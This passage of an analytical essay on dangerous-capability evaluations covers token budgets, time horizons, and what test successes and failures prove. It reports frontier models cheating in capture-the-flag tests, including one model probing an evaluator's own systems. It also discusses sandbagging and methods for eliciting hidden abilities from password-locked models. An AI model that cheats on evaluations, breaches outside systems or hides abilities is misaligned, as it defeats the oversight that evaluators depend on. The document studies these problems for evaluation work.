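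A token cap tends to cut off the longer tasks. For 78 of its own cyber tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks, AISI plotted the fewest tokens any model had needed against the time a skilled person would take. Longer tasks needed more tokens in both sets, though with considerable scatter. The fitted relationship is a power law with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0, where 1 would mean that a task twice as long needs twice as many tokens. AISI also gives rules of thumb (thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour, billions for a week), but these rise faster than the fitted exponent allows and are best treated as loose. The Last Ones would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

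For this reason, the token budget has a large effect on a model's time horizon. The 80% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human takes, that the model has an 80% chance of completing. On AISI's cyber tasks, increasing the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised the frontier horizon from roughly 2 hours to roughly 14. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours.

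A sevenfold longer time horizon doesn't necessarily mean that the model is seven times better in any other sense. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's measurements for 228 software tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that difficulty for the AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. AISI's increases lie above the 2-to-30-minute range, so they reflect a real gain in difficulty if its cyber tasks behave like METR's software tasks.

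### Why newer models gain more

Newer models gain more from a larger token budget, so evaluators can't correct every low-budget result by the same factor. When AISI fitted the trend for models from the past year, horizons grew about 60% more steeply at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

Any fixed correction therefore goes out of date. In February, AISI estimated that the cyber horizon under the 2.5-million-token cap doubled every 4.7 months. If we assume that rate for the small budget and a rate 60% higher for the large one, the ratio between the two horizons doubles 0.6 × 12/4.7 ≈ 1.5 times in a year, which multiplies it by about 2.9. An evaluator who corrected a new model's horizon with a factor measured on a year-old model would then get a result nearly three times too low. This estimate is rough, because AISI based the 4.7-month figure on a longer period than the comparison of budgets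 covers.

Older models often lost track of what they had done or failed to recover from a mistake, so a larger budget mostly prolonged their unsuccessful attempts. McFadyen and colleagues divided the improvement in newer models into reach, consistency and token savings. They counted a task as within a model's reach if at least two separate attempts solved it. Newer models had greater reach on all six benchmarks in this analysis (the five main ones and the capture-the-flag tasks), and on three of them, including the cyber tasks, the gains were significantly concentrated on harder tasks. Newer models also solved the tasks within their reach more consistently on every benchmark except HealthBench, and they used fewer tokens on four of the six.

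A small token budget will stop a model partway through a long attack that it could finish with a larger one. Suppose two models both score 5% under a tight token cap, but with a generous budget the older one scores 8% and the newer one 30%. If the generous budget is the reference effort, the realised share r is 0.63 for the older model and 0.17 for the newer. Nobody could distinguish the models by their capped scores, even though both were tested with the same set-up.

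However, the gap doesn't widen for every kind of effort. On all five main benchmarks, newer models tended to gain less from splitting the budget among separate attempts. They also gained less from resubmitting answers on Humanity's Last Exam and TerminalBench, probably because they got more tasks right the first time. A developer may therefore think ten short attempts are generous to a new model when one long attempt would have raised its score more.

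### Where extra effort buys little

HealthBench is the clearest exception to the pattern. Increasing the number of tokens from 16,000 to 10 million, a factor of about 600, raised the score by 0.3 points. AISI suggests that compute helps most where a model can check its own work by running code or testing an exploit, and helps little where feedback is weak or absent. McFadyen and colleagues are less sure that this explains the HealthBench result, since the scaffold or the automatic grader could also be responsible. Allowing several answers, another kind of elicitation effort, did raise the best score that models achieved on the test.

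Other studies also find tasks on which a larger budget helps little or not at all. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compared an offensive security benchmark, Cybench, with a defensive one in which the model investigates attacks. A larger budget raised success on Cybench but did not meaningfully improve defence. *On Test-Time Scaling for Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that letting models write more than 300 tokens about an image sometimes lowered their scores, mainly on tasks that required little reasoning. In the study of AI agents that train other models, about 90% of the improvement on a set of school mathematics problems came in the first half of the token budget, and the remaining 11 million tokens or so added 2.1 points.

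Scores therefore depend strongly on effort for offensive cyber tasks, and less or not at all for some others. The June study doesn't show where tests of biological and chemical weapons knowledge fall, because none of its seven benchmarks covers them. A test's format is also a poor guide to how much its scores depend on effort. HealthBench and Humanity's Last Exam both consist of questions and written answers, but only scores on Humanity's Last Exam changed substantially with larger budgets.

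Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* raises a different objection, about how to interpret the rising curves. A model may use more tokens because the job is bigger, as a person would use more hours, or because it is spending more relative to what a person would cost for the same job. Redwood uses "inference scaling" only for the second case, and expects that most progress during 2025 came from models doing bigger jobs at a similar fraction of human cost. Its graphs use invented data for illustration, so they don't establish whether this is true. But AISI's finding that tokens rise roughly in step with human working time is about what Redwood would predict.

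On this view, testers who cap a model at 2.5 million tokens on a task that takes a human expert 14 hours are stopping it too early, so its failure doesn't necessarily mean it resisted elicitation. This makes the high-budget results seem less unusual and weakens the argument that only an attacker willing to spend heavily could reproduce them. AISI's runs with a 50-million-token cap cost about $10 on average, far less than a security specialist would charge for 14 hours.

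Redwood's distinction also suggests that evaluators could set each task's budget in proportion to the cost of paying a person to do it, which would be a better reference effort than the same number of tokens for every task. The model would then get a comparable chance at a 10-minute task and a 20-hour task, and failing the longer one would be stronger evidence about its ability than under a fixed budget.

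## Why a success gives a lower bound, and when it does not

Defenders of evaluations can best answer the sceptical argument when a model succeeds. If a model breaks into a test network after its testers have spent one afternoon on the scaffold, it can break into that network, though more work might have got it further. Barnett and Thiergart, who doubt much of what evaluations are used for, accept that a success "conclusively establishes" the capability it displays. Demonstrated capabilities are therefore a lower bound on what the model can do.

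The same point follows from p = θr. The realised share r is at most 1, so the tested success rate p can't be higher than the ceiling θ, and any lower limit on p is also a lower limit on θ, even if r is unknown. The invented team spent two months on a scaffold, and its model completed 12 of 20 network-attack tasks. If p were about 39%, the model would complete 12 or more tasks only 5% of the time, so the 95% lower limit on p, and hence on θ, is about 39%.

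One success in 20 attempts excludes a ceiling of zero, because a model with θ = 0 would never succeed. The lower limit is only about 0.26% (1 − 0.95^(1/20)), but a single real success still refutes "incapable" for every reader who had not already ruled out θ > 0, regardless of how much effort the testers made.

The sceptic's premise that nobody can infer ability from a score without assuming something about effort therefore holds only for claims that a model's ability is below some level or close to some figure. Evaluators can infer that ability is at least a certain level without such an assumption, and this is often the kind of claim that triggers safeguards. If a developer's rule requires safeguards once the ceiling reaches 30%, a score of 12 out of 20 is enough to trigger them.

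If the rule sets the threshold at 60%, the result doesn't show whether the model can reach it, because the model's maximum score could be anywhere from 39% to 100%. GPT-4 Turbo's 5% on buffer overflows was also a valid but very loose lower bound. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that security measures must at least guard against the capabilities shown, but that nobody can be certain how much further the measures need to go.

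The inference holds only if the successes are real and the testers gave the model nothing that the reference effort leaves out. If they gave it something extra, r could be greater than 1.

### When the model cheats

Even a small chance of false successes greatly weakens the evidence that a success provides. Suppose each task has a 1% chance of recording a false success. An incapable model would then score at least one success on 20 tasks about 18% of the time, because 1 − 0.99^20 ≈ 0.18. A capable model (θ = 0.2) tested at full effort would do so 99% of the time, so getting at least one success favours "capable" by a factor of only 5.4. If the testers realised a tenth of the ceiling (r = 0.1), the factor is 2.5. A success would refute "incapable" if false successes were impossible, but here it is fairly weak evidence, and its strength again depends on r.

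Models do try to pass evaluations by cheating. In July 2026, the AI Security Institute published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, an analysis of its capture-the-flag tests. It defined cheating as trying to reach the goal by a shortcut that was outside the task's scope or against its rules. Models searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems that were not the target and probed the evaluation software for the answer. Each of the five models cheated in some of its 475 runs. The rates ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

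These rates count attempts, so they don't show how much cheating raised any model's score. AISI reviews transcripts by hand for all its published capability results and knows of no successful cheating in those results. It warns that its automatic monitor may have missed some attempts and that reviewers can't rely on the models to report them. When asked, models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Claude Opus 4.7 left no written reasoning for 87% of the actions the monitor flagged, according to The Decoder.

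In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) measured how cheating affects scores. They gave 22 models the same 23 capture-the-flag tasks from Cybench, with web access, under three sets of instructions. One didn't mention cheating, a standard one told the model to solve the task legitimately, and a severe one listed the prohibited actions and threatened automatic failure. When the instructions didn't mention cheating, the models passed 41.5% of tasks on average, but only 26.1% without any sign of cheating.

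| Model | Passes, no instruction | Clean passes, no instruction | Clean passes, standard instruction | Clean passes, severe instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 10 | 2 | 9 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9 | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19 | 8 | 20 | 14 |
| GPT-5.5 | 19 | 15 | 17 | 16 |

Kouremetis and colleagues describe GPT-5.4's score as inflated fivefold because only two of its ten passes were clean. But the same model solved nine tasks cleanly when told not to cheat. It had apparently looked up answers it could have worked out, so ten passes was much closer to its ability than two. Grok 4.20, by contrast, had two clean passes out of five with no instruction and only one out of four under the severe instruction not to cheat.

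Counting cheated passes as failures therefore gives a safe lower bound if reviewers catch every cheated pass, but the bound can be very loose. Testers can tighten it by preventing cheating instead of subtracting cheated passes afterwards. Instructions alone won't prevent all cheating, since eight models still had cheated passes under the severe instruction. Kouremetis and colleagues regard cutting off internet access, isolating the test environment and using unreleased tasks as the gold standard.

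How evaluators treat cheating can matter more than anything else about a result. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had run on the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Under METR's usual rule, which scores cheating as failure, the model's estimated time horizon at a 50% success rate was 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40. Discarding the runs with cheating gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400, because several of the most informative long tasks then had no data left. Counting the cheating as success gave more than 270 hours.

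METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement. The most defensible lower bound is probably 5 hours, the bottom of the first interval, which gives the model no credit for anything it got by cheating. But METR also wanted to say that the model was not far ahead of others, which a lower bound can't support. For that claim, it relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The claim therefore rested on what METR would have expected of a new model before testing it.

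Some cheating is evidence of a different capability. One AISI task was impossible to solve because of a configuration mistake, and the model kept trying to cheat. It ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own evaluation systems, and AISI says this could have worked if those systems had been less secure. If the model had got in, it would have failed the task as written but shown that it could break into a real network. A cyber evaluator who recorded only "cheated, failed" would leave out the most alarming result of the test. Reading the answer from a carelessly placed file shows much less, so someone has to look at what the model did.

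### Known answers and outside help

A model can also succeed, without breaking any rule, because the solution was in its training data. Such contamination is harder to detect than a web search, which leaves a record. *CTFusion* (2026) gives an idea of how much published solutions can help. Giving an agent web access raised its success rate on a set of older capture-the-flag problems from 12.59% to 24.07%, and the logs contained 71 cheating attempts. In 63 of these, the agent copied the hidden string from an outside source. Web access also has legitimate uses, so published solutions may not account for the whole increase.

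Whether a success still gives a lower bound when the answer was already available to the model depends on the claim. It does if the claim is that the model can exploit publicly documented flaws, because finding the documentation is part of that task and real attackers do it too. But a remembered exploit is no evidence for the stronger claim that the model can find new flaws. OpenAI retested Astra on 20 recently disclosed flaws, which was a way of supporting that stronger claim.

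Help from evaluators raises a similar problem. An expert who tells a model that it has misread an error message may have supplied a step the model could not manage alone. The success is then a fair lower bound on what an attacker with an equally good expert could do with the model, but it may overstate what a novice could do.

Feedback from the test can also help a model succeed. Suppose a model always narrows a question down to five candidate answers, one of them right, but can't identify which. If the test lets it submit answers until one is marked correct, it solves every task within five tries, so p = 1. A user who has to act on a single answer gets it right 20% of the time. If that user's situation is the reference effort, θ = 0.2 and r = 5, so the tested success rate is five times the ceiling it was supposed to bound from below.

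A success can also depend on evaluators' special access. METR, for instance, could use a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol. A success with such a version gives a lower bound on what the underlying model can do, but ordinary users may get much less out of the released product.

Even an unaided success on a fresh task shows only that the model can do that task and, with enough successes, others drawn from the same pool. Barnett and Thiergart point out that real tasks do not come from a standard set. Under METR's strictest scoring, GPT-5.6 Sol had even odds of completing software tasks that take a person about 11 hours. But OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 35% of real research tasks of four to eight hours without human help. The two figures come from different tasks and possibly different models, so the comparison is loose. Still, it would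 be unwise to treat an 11-hour horizon on a test as a lower bound on what the model can do in a real job.

The gap may be wider for work that is hard to grade. METR's November update added more open-ended tasks, including one in which models designed new AI evaluations. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of these designs useful. Barnett and Thiergart note that performance can also be better in the field than in the test, because a real setting may allow approaches the evaluators never thought of.

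### Choosing the best of many set-ups

Good elicitation involves trying many set-ups, and evaluators usually report the one that worked best. This biases the reported score upward even when every success is real. Suppose a team tries 20 set-ups on the same 50 tasks, and each has a true success rate of 10%. Each set-up solves five tasks on average, but if their results are independent of each other, the best-scoring one solves 9.3 on average. The team would then report a score of about 19% for a set-up that would solve only about 10% of new tasks.

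Reporting a lower limit instead of the raw score helps, but not enough. A 95% lower limit is allowed to be wrong, meaning higher than the true rate, 5% of the time. With 20 independent set-ups that each use this allowance in full, the chance that at least one limit is wrong is

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64

A team that quotes the highest of the 20 limits therefore can't call it a 95% limit. The problem is somewhat milder here because successes come in whole numbers. The exact limit is wrong only if a set-up solves ten or more tasks, which has a probability of about 2.5% for each set-up, so the chance that at least one of the 20 limits is wrong is 39%. The error is also likely to be small, since ten successes in 50 give a lower limit of 11.3% when the true rate is 10%. Quoting the 18% itself as a demonstrated success rate is the more serious mistake.

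A team can correct for having tried many set-ups by choosing one on some tasks and scoring it on others. Luck in the first group doesn't carry over to the second, so the second score is a fair measure of the chosen set-up, however many the team tried. The result is less precise because fewer tasks are scored. A set-up that solves 20 of 50 tasks has a 95% lower limit of about 28%, and one that solves 10 of 25 has a limit of about 24%. A team that tried 20 set-ups but has too few tasks to split could instead compute a 99.75% lower limit for each, which keeps the chance that any limit is too high at or below 5%, whether or not the set-ups' results are independent.

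Selection distorts success rates but doesn't cast doubt on individual successes. If only one of the 20 set-ups breaks into a network, the break-in still happened. An attacker who can recognise a success could run all 20 and keep whatever works. If each set-up had an independent 10% chance of solving a given task, the chance that at least one would solve it would be 1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 88%. Real set-ups tend to fail on the same hard tasks, so the true figure would be lower, but it could easily exceed the 18% that looked inflated. The team needs to say whether its claim is about one set-up or the whole collection. If it means the whole collection, it needs to count everything spent on running all 20 as elicitation effort.

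### How far the bound lags behind the model

A valid lower bound may still rise too late to be useful. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) model this problem mathematically in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*. They assume that evaluators can place dangers on a single scale of severity and have tests all along it. An AI system always fails tests above its true level, y. It passes those at or below y only some of the time, at a rate called the test sensitivity. The evaluators' estimate is the highest level at which the system passes a test.

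Write s(u) for the sensitivity at level u. For the estimate to be no higher than some level x, the system must miss every test between x and y. The probability of this is

P(estimate ≤ x) = exp(−∫ s(u) du), with the integral running from x to y

If s is constant, a system that is d units past a danger threshold goes undetected with probability exp(−s·d). The average gap between the estimate and the truth settles at about 1/s. Bova and colleagues illustrate this on a scale from 0 to 10 with the threshold at 5. Their examples correspond to the sensitivities below, which are invented and do not describe any actual evaluation.

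| Test sensitivity | Undetected one unit past the threshold | Still undetected at level 10 | Average delay if detected (units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 throughout | 14% | below 0.01% | 0.5 |
| 0.5 throughout | 61% | 8% | 1.5 |
| 2, falling to 0.1 above level 6 | 14% | 9% | just under 0.5 |
| 0.5, falling to 0.1 above level 6 | 61% | 41% | 1.27 |

The bottom row is the worrying one because the tests never detect the crossing in 41% of cases. The average delay leaves those cases out, which is the only reason it is shorter than with a constant sensitivity of 0.5. Evaluators who looked back at the crossings they had caught would think they were doing well.

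Bova and colleagues expect something like this drop in sensitivity in practice. Competition leaves developers less time to build tests for the next level of danger, so early investment keeps the estimate accurate for a while, but then it quickly falls behind the actual danger. If evaluators concentrate on tests just beyond the current estimate, the gap grows steadily, because each estimate is already too low when they use it to choose the next tests. If they concentrate only on the threshold, they can't see models approaching it. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing a fixed budget between tests just beyond the current estimate and tests at the threshold.

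Their model also rules out false passes, an assumption they acknowledge is unrealistic. When the estimate is the highest test passed, one undetected cheat on a severe test would set the estimate by itself. In the version where results carry over as AI systems improve, the estimate can never come down.

In this model, elicitation effort would affect the sensitivity s, since a system tested with weak tools passes fewer of the tests within its ability. Evaluators can claim that a system has reached at least the level of its highest genuine pass without knowing s. But they need s to estimate how far beyond that level the system may already be, and Bova and colleagues found it difficult to infer s from real evaluations, including METR's.

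## How much a failure tells us when effort is unknown

A model's failure on a test supports the claim that it lacks an ability only if several other assumptions hold. *Safety Cases* (2024) lists them in its standard "inability argument", the argument that an AI system is too weak to cause unacceptable harm. For the argument to work, a red team (people who act as attackers) must have worked out how users or the system itself could cause the harm, and designed proxy tasks that the system would have to manage before it could do so. The system must fail these tasks even after fine-tuning, and fine-tuning must reliably bring out the abilities they require. The system must also stay incapable while in use, and the red team must be about as good as real users at thinking of harmful plans.

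For the invented model that scored 0 of 20, the step from "it failed" to "it cannot" needs four premises:

- The testers' effort would have revealed the ability if the model had it.
- The tasks are a good stand-in for the harm.
- Later elicitation methods will not do much better.
- The model was trying.

### Defending the premises

Testers have the most trouble showing that they tried hard enough when the worry is what the model might do by itself, because matching the effort of likely attackers is then not enough. They usually respond by fine-tuning the model on the dangerous task. This works only if the practice tasks are similar enough to the test tasks that a weakness on the test also shows up on the practice tasks. The example solutions must also be better than what the model already produces, and testers must be able to afford enough of them. Expert solutions to a long network attack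 are expensive, and an expert's way of working may not suit a model that can try hundreds of approaches in an afternoon.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) shows how a developer would defend its choice of tasks for cyberattacks. The developer starts with a risk model, such as an attacker using AI to discover and exploit software flaws, and turns it into specific tasks, with separate ones for discovery and exploitation. It then has to justify each task as a strong indicator of real-world skill and explain why the evaluation is sufficient evidence that the system can't do the task. A model might fail 20 tasks that require writing exploits and still greatly help an attacker who breaks in with stolen passwords.

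The premise about later methods is much easier to defend for a model that stays on the developer's servers. The developer can repeat the test when a better scaffold appears and add safeguards if the score jumps. A developer that releases the weights can't take them back, so its conclusion has to hold for methods nobody has invented yet.

The remaining premise is that the model was trying. A model may deliberately underperform on a test it could pass. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) argues that no amount of watching the model's behaviour can rule this out.

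Mahran describes models and evaluators by the distinctions they can draw. Suppose a test shows a model two versions of a program, one with a security flaw and one with the flaw repaired, and asks whether each is safe. A model that can't tell the versions apart must give the same answer to both, so it gets one wrong, but a model that can tell them apart may also answer this way. Answering both correctly therefore shows that the model can draw the distinction, but giving identical answers doesn't show that it can't. Mahran proves a general version of this asymmetry and concludes that behavioural tests can show that a model draws certain distinctions, but can't rule out that it draws others unless the model cooperates. A developer that argues for inability from behaviour alone is therefore assuming, explicitly or not, that the model cooperated.

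Blood tests don't have this problem, because a blood sample cannot choose whether to react. But the theorem concerns only the ability to draw distinctions, which is necessary for doing a task but not sufficient. It shows that a set of misleading replies exists, not that any actual model could work out what they are. It also doesn't apply when evaluators change the model, as they do in fine-tuning. Most importantly, it rules out proof of inability, which evaluators rarely need. They need to know how improbable the failures would be if the model were capable.

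### The weight of a failure

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives a formula for this. Kaur works for the research group of a security company, APIsec, and the paper is a preprint, but the algebra is short enough for anyone to check. Let q1 be the probability that one trial of a test succeeds on a capable model, and q0 the probability that it succeeds on an incapable one. The second can be above zero because some successes are false, or because "incapable" means only that the model is below a threshold. If n independent trials all fail, the likelihood ratio is

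[(1 − q1)/(1 − q0)]^n

This formula has the capable model's probability in the numerator, so smaller values are stronger evidence of inability. The earlier example used the inverse ratio. With q1 = 0.2, q0 = 0 and n = 20, the formula gives 0.0115, or 1/87.

Kaur measures evidence in bits, where one bit halves the odds that the model is capable. The table is for a reader who starts with a 20% probability that the model is capable. It uses Kaur's illustrative rates, which were not measured on any real test.

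| Test | Failed trials | Evidence (bits) | Probability that the model is capable |
|---|---|---|---|
| q1 = 0.9, q0 = 0.1 | 1 | 3.17 | 2.7% |
| q1 = 0.9, q0 = 0.85 | 1 | 0.58 | 14.3% |
| q1 = 0.9, q0 = 0.85 | 5 | 2.92 | 3.2% |

Both tests succeed on 90% of capable models, but one also succeeds on most incapable models. Five failures of that test are weaker evidence that a model is incapable than one failure of the other test. If a red team reports a 90% success rate on capable models, a reader therefore also needs to know how often its test succeeds on incapable ones.

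Failures are also weak evidence when even a dangerous model would rarely succeed. Kaur considers 520 prompts that all fail to produce a harmful answer. If a dangerous model would produce one on 1% of prompts and an acceptable model on 0.5%, the 520 failures multiply the odds that the model is acceptable by nearly 14. If both rates are ten times lower, the factor is only 1.3. For the broadest hypothesis, that the model could produce the harmful output under some elicitation procedure, Kaur puts the likelihood ratio at about 1 however many prompts fail.

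The formula is easy to misuse because n is the number of independent trials. When an expert sends a model a hundred prompts and adapts each one to the last reply, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial. A second trial means starting again with a different operator or random seed and carrying nothing over. For similar tasks in a fixed test, Kaur recommends a standard statistical model, the beta-binomial. If the tasks in the invented test have a mild correlation of 0.1, the beta-binomial raises the probability that the capable model scores 0 of 20 from 1.2% to about 10%. The evidence for "incapable" then falls from a factor of 87 to about 10.

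### One fault behind every failure

Correlation does far more damage if a single fault can make every task fail. Perhaps the scaffold cuts off long outputs, or the testers never gave the model a tool that all 20 attacks require. Let ε be the probability that, if the model is capable, the elicitation would miss its ability on every task. (Effort usually comes in degrees, but the all-or-nothing case is the simplest.) With no false successes, the likelihood ratio for n failures becomes

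ε + (1 − ε)(1 − q1)^n

Adding tasks shrinks the second term towards zero but doesn't change the first, so the ratio never falls below ε. This holds even with false successes, because the probability of failing every task is at least ε for a capable model and at most 1 for an incapable one.

The next table again starts from a 20% probability that the model is capable, and assumes a capable model would solve a fifth of the tasks if elicitation worked.

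| ε | After 5 failures | After 20 failures | After 100 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.6% | 0.3% | below 0.0001% |
| 0.01 | 7.7% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| 0.05 | 8.3% | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| 0.2 | 10.4% | 5.0% | 4.8% |
| 0.5 | 14.2% | 11.2% | 11.1% |

A reader who thinks the elicitation is as likely as not to miss the ability can never put the probability that the model has it below about 11%, however many tasks the model fails. If the chance of a miss is 5% (ε = 0.05), the limit is about 1.2%, and 20 failed tasks already bring the probability close to it. In either case, another 80 failed tasks would lower the probability very little.

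These limits can decide whether a model needs safeguards. For a developer that considers a missed capability 50 times as bad as needless safeguards, the highest acceptable probability was 2%. With a 20% prior, no number of failures can bring the probability that low unless ε is below 0.08. If the developer considers a missed capability 200 times as bad, ε must be below 0.02.

Few developers could defend figures that low by argument alone. Suppose each of the four premises independently has a 95% chance of being true, and that if any one is false, the evaluation would miss the ability on every task. Then ε = 1 − 0.95^4 ≈ 0.19, and the probability that the model is capable stays above 4.4%.

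Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, show the same effect in police line-ups where every witness picks the same suspect. They start from even odds of guilt and use published error rates, under which a witness misses a guilty suspect 48% of the time and picks an innocent one about 13% of the time. They then add a 1% chance that the police ran the line-up so badly that nine witnesses in ten would pick the suspect whether or not the suspect was guilty. No number of unanimous witnesses can then raise the probability of guilt to 95%. Past a certain point, each further witness who agrees lowers it, because witnesses make mistakes even in a fair line-up, so perfect agreement suggests a biased one.

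A long run of failed tasks can also suggest that the test is broken. Suppose that each task has a 1% chance of recording a false success when the test works, and that there is a 5% chance that a software fault is recording every attempt as a failure. From the same 20% prior, the probability that the model is capable falls to about 1.7% after 28 failures, then rises to 3% after 100 and 18% after 500. After 500 tasks, a working test should have recorded a few false successes, so a software fault is the more likely explanation and the probability is almost back to the prior.

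Evaluators can get below the limit by changing the elicitation instead of adding tasks. If five teams each build a set-up from scratch, and each independently has a 50% chance of missing the ability, the chance that all five miss it is about 3%. This lowers the limit on the probability from 11% to 0.8%. Real teams read the same papers and copy the same scaffolds, so five teams probably provide less evidence than five independent trials would.

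### Testing the test on a model with a known ability

A better way to learn about q1 and ε is to measure them with a positive control, a model the testers already know has the ability. They run their set-up on it exactly as they would on the new model and see whether the ability appears. Kaur thinks a null result can't be weighed without this measurement, and complains that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their procedures succeed on them.

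If the set-up gets 0 of 20 from a control known to solve 12, the new model's zeros are close to worthless as evidence. If the control does well, the testers have ruled out some gross faults, but one control cannot show that ε is small. If the set-up works on every control the testers try, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is 45% with five controls and 26% with ten. Getting the bound below 8%, which the developer in the example needed, takes 36 controls without a miss, and getting it below 5% takes 59. Even these figures assume that the new model is like a random draw from the same population as the controls.

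Developers rarely know of an ability that a model has but doesn't show, so Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) created models with known hidden abilities for *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They trained small language models to answer well only when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They could use the password to see how well each model could perform. They then tried to recover that performance without the password on programming problems, mathematics, criticism of faulty code and multiple-choice questions.

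Fine-tuning on good examples worked very well. On tasks with long answers, a single worked example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, while multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred. Examples in one area often unlocked the ability in others, even when the researchers had used a different password for each. But training on an area that had never been locked was not very effective. Even good examples left a large gap in performance on code criticism.

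The quality of the examples also limited how much performance the researchers could recover. When the solutions came from a weaker model, the locked model did better than that model but often stayed far below its own full ability, however many solutions it saw. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens an Anthropic evaluation of Claude 3, which used examples from an earlier Claude. The same problem would arise with models that surpass human experts, since nobody could write good enough examples. The alternative is reinforcement learning, in which the model makes attempts and the training rewards the correct ones. This recovered most of the performance on programming and code criticism but did worse on mathematics, where the locked model almost never produced a correct answer to reward.

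### A failed method that later worked

In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter and colleagues compared more methods. They used password-locked models and "circuit-broken" models, which had extra training to make the ability harder to recover. Prompting recovered the ability of both kinds on multiple-choice questions, but on programming, only fine-tuning worked on the circuit-broken model. Activation steering, which alters a model's internal state while it runs, failed. Hofstätter and colleagues recommended fine-tuning.

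The earlier conclusion about steering held for about a year. The method behind it only pushed the model's internal state in a chosen direction. In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) instead set that state to the value it has when the same model answers at full ability. On the 2025 study's released models, this recovered 99% and 94% of the hidden performance in two cases and 44% in a third. It recovered at least 94% on eleven locked models that they built themselves, but did not restore the circuit-broken models.

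An evaluator who relied on steering in 2025 would have recorded failures on models that had the ability, and would have had a published comparison to explain why. This is a small example of a later method doing much better. The 2026 method also has a weakness as a test of new models, because it needs a few examples of the model answering at full ability. Evaluators can get these from a control by typing the password, but they may have none for a new model that has never shown the ability.

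Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) face the same difficulty in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*. They instructed four models to answer badly and compared their internal activity with that of the same models when answering honestly. They then switched off the components whose connections had changed most. In all four models, this recovered more performance than switching off randomly chosen components did on average, and it lowered honest accuracy by at most 1.25 percentage points. But the gain varied between models, and beating a random choice is a much lower standard than recovering the whole ability.

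A method can even succeed on some controls and fail on others of the same general type. Mahran describes experiments in which Tice and colleagues raised the scores of two password-locked models by adding random noise to the models' weights. Le and colleagues tried adding noise to their eleven locked models, and it failed on all of them.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), from the AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic, came closest to the conditions of a real evaluation. One team prepared five models, two of which hid an ability on some tasks, and a second team had to find out which. With 160 hours and no permission to train the models, the second team classified one of the five correctly. With another 80 hours and permission to train, it got two right.

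Training on just one correct example from the test did restore full performance in both models that were hiding an ability. Neither fine-tuning on other tasks nor training against refusals worked. The second team still did badly because the training that worked sometimes raised the scores of ordinary models too, so a rise did not prove that anything had been hidden. This doesn't matter for measuring how well a model can do after training, but as a test of what the model could do beforehand, the method has a high q1 and an uncertain q0.

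### Why a control may not resemble the target

These results are encouraging for fine-tuning, but with two successes out of two, the miss rate could still be as high as 78% (the 95% upper bound). Taylor and colleagues say they can offer no statistical guarantees, and that password-locked models may be easier to elicit than models that underperform for other reasons. Both of their models were also derived from Llama 3.3 70B.

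Greenblatt and colleagues give several reasons why their own controls might be too easy. A password-locked model can follow one simple rule, whereas a real ability might stay hidden for reasons that depend on the context in complicated ways. The researchers also trained the models to be good at the hidden task, which may have made the ability easier to elicit than it would naturally be. In a small experiment, models locked from the start of their training could still be unlocked, but this took two to four times as much data as it did for models locked afterwards.

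For the 20 network attacks, a bigger worry is that these controls test for the wrong fault. They show whether training can uncover an ability that the right prompt would also have uncovered. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that they provide little evidence about what better tools or further training could add, and on cyber tasks a larger token budget alone changes scores a great deal. A more relevant control would be an earlier model that has already solved many of the attacks with better tools and a larger token budget. The developer could run it with the same three-day scaffold and token cap as the new model. Newer models tend to gain more from large budgets, though, so even this control could overstate how well the three-day set-up brings out the new model's abilities.

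Every positive control also has an ability that somebody has already elicited, so none can represent an ability that all current methods miss. The premise about later methods is supposed to exclude that case. Kaur adds that if the new model behaves differently when tested and the control does not, the measured q1 will be too high and the failure will be weaker evidence than the formula implies.

A developer can put a rough number on these doubts. Suppose its set-up has worked perfectly on a long series of controls, but the developer thinks there is a 20% chance that the new model differs from them in some important way and, if so, a 50% chance that the set-up would miss the ability. Multiplying these gives ε = 0.1. With a 20% prior, the probability that the model is capable cannot fall below 2.4%, so the developer that could accept at most 2% still has to add safeguards.

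## Prior beliefs about ability and effort, and what more data cannot settle

That last calculation used a 20% prior and a 20% chance that the new model differs from the controls, and neither number came from a test. According to the remaining premise of the sceptical argument, the assumption about effort cannot come from the score data, so it must come from somebody's prior. Statisticians' standard reply to complaints about priors is to collect more data. This usually brings people who start with different priors to agree on the tested success rate p, as the priors "wash out", but it does not bring them to agree on the ceiling θ.

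### Priors on the tested success rate

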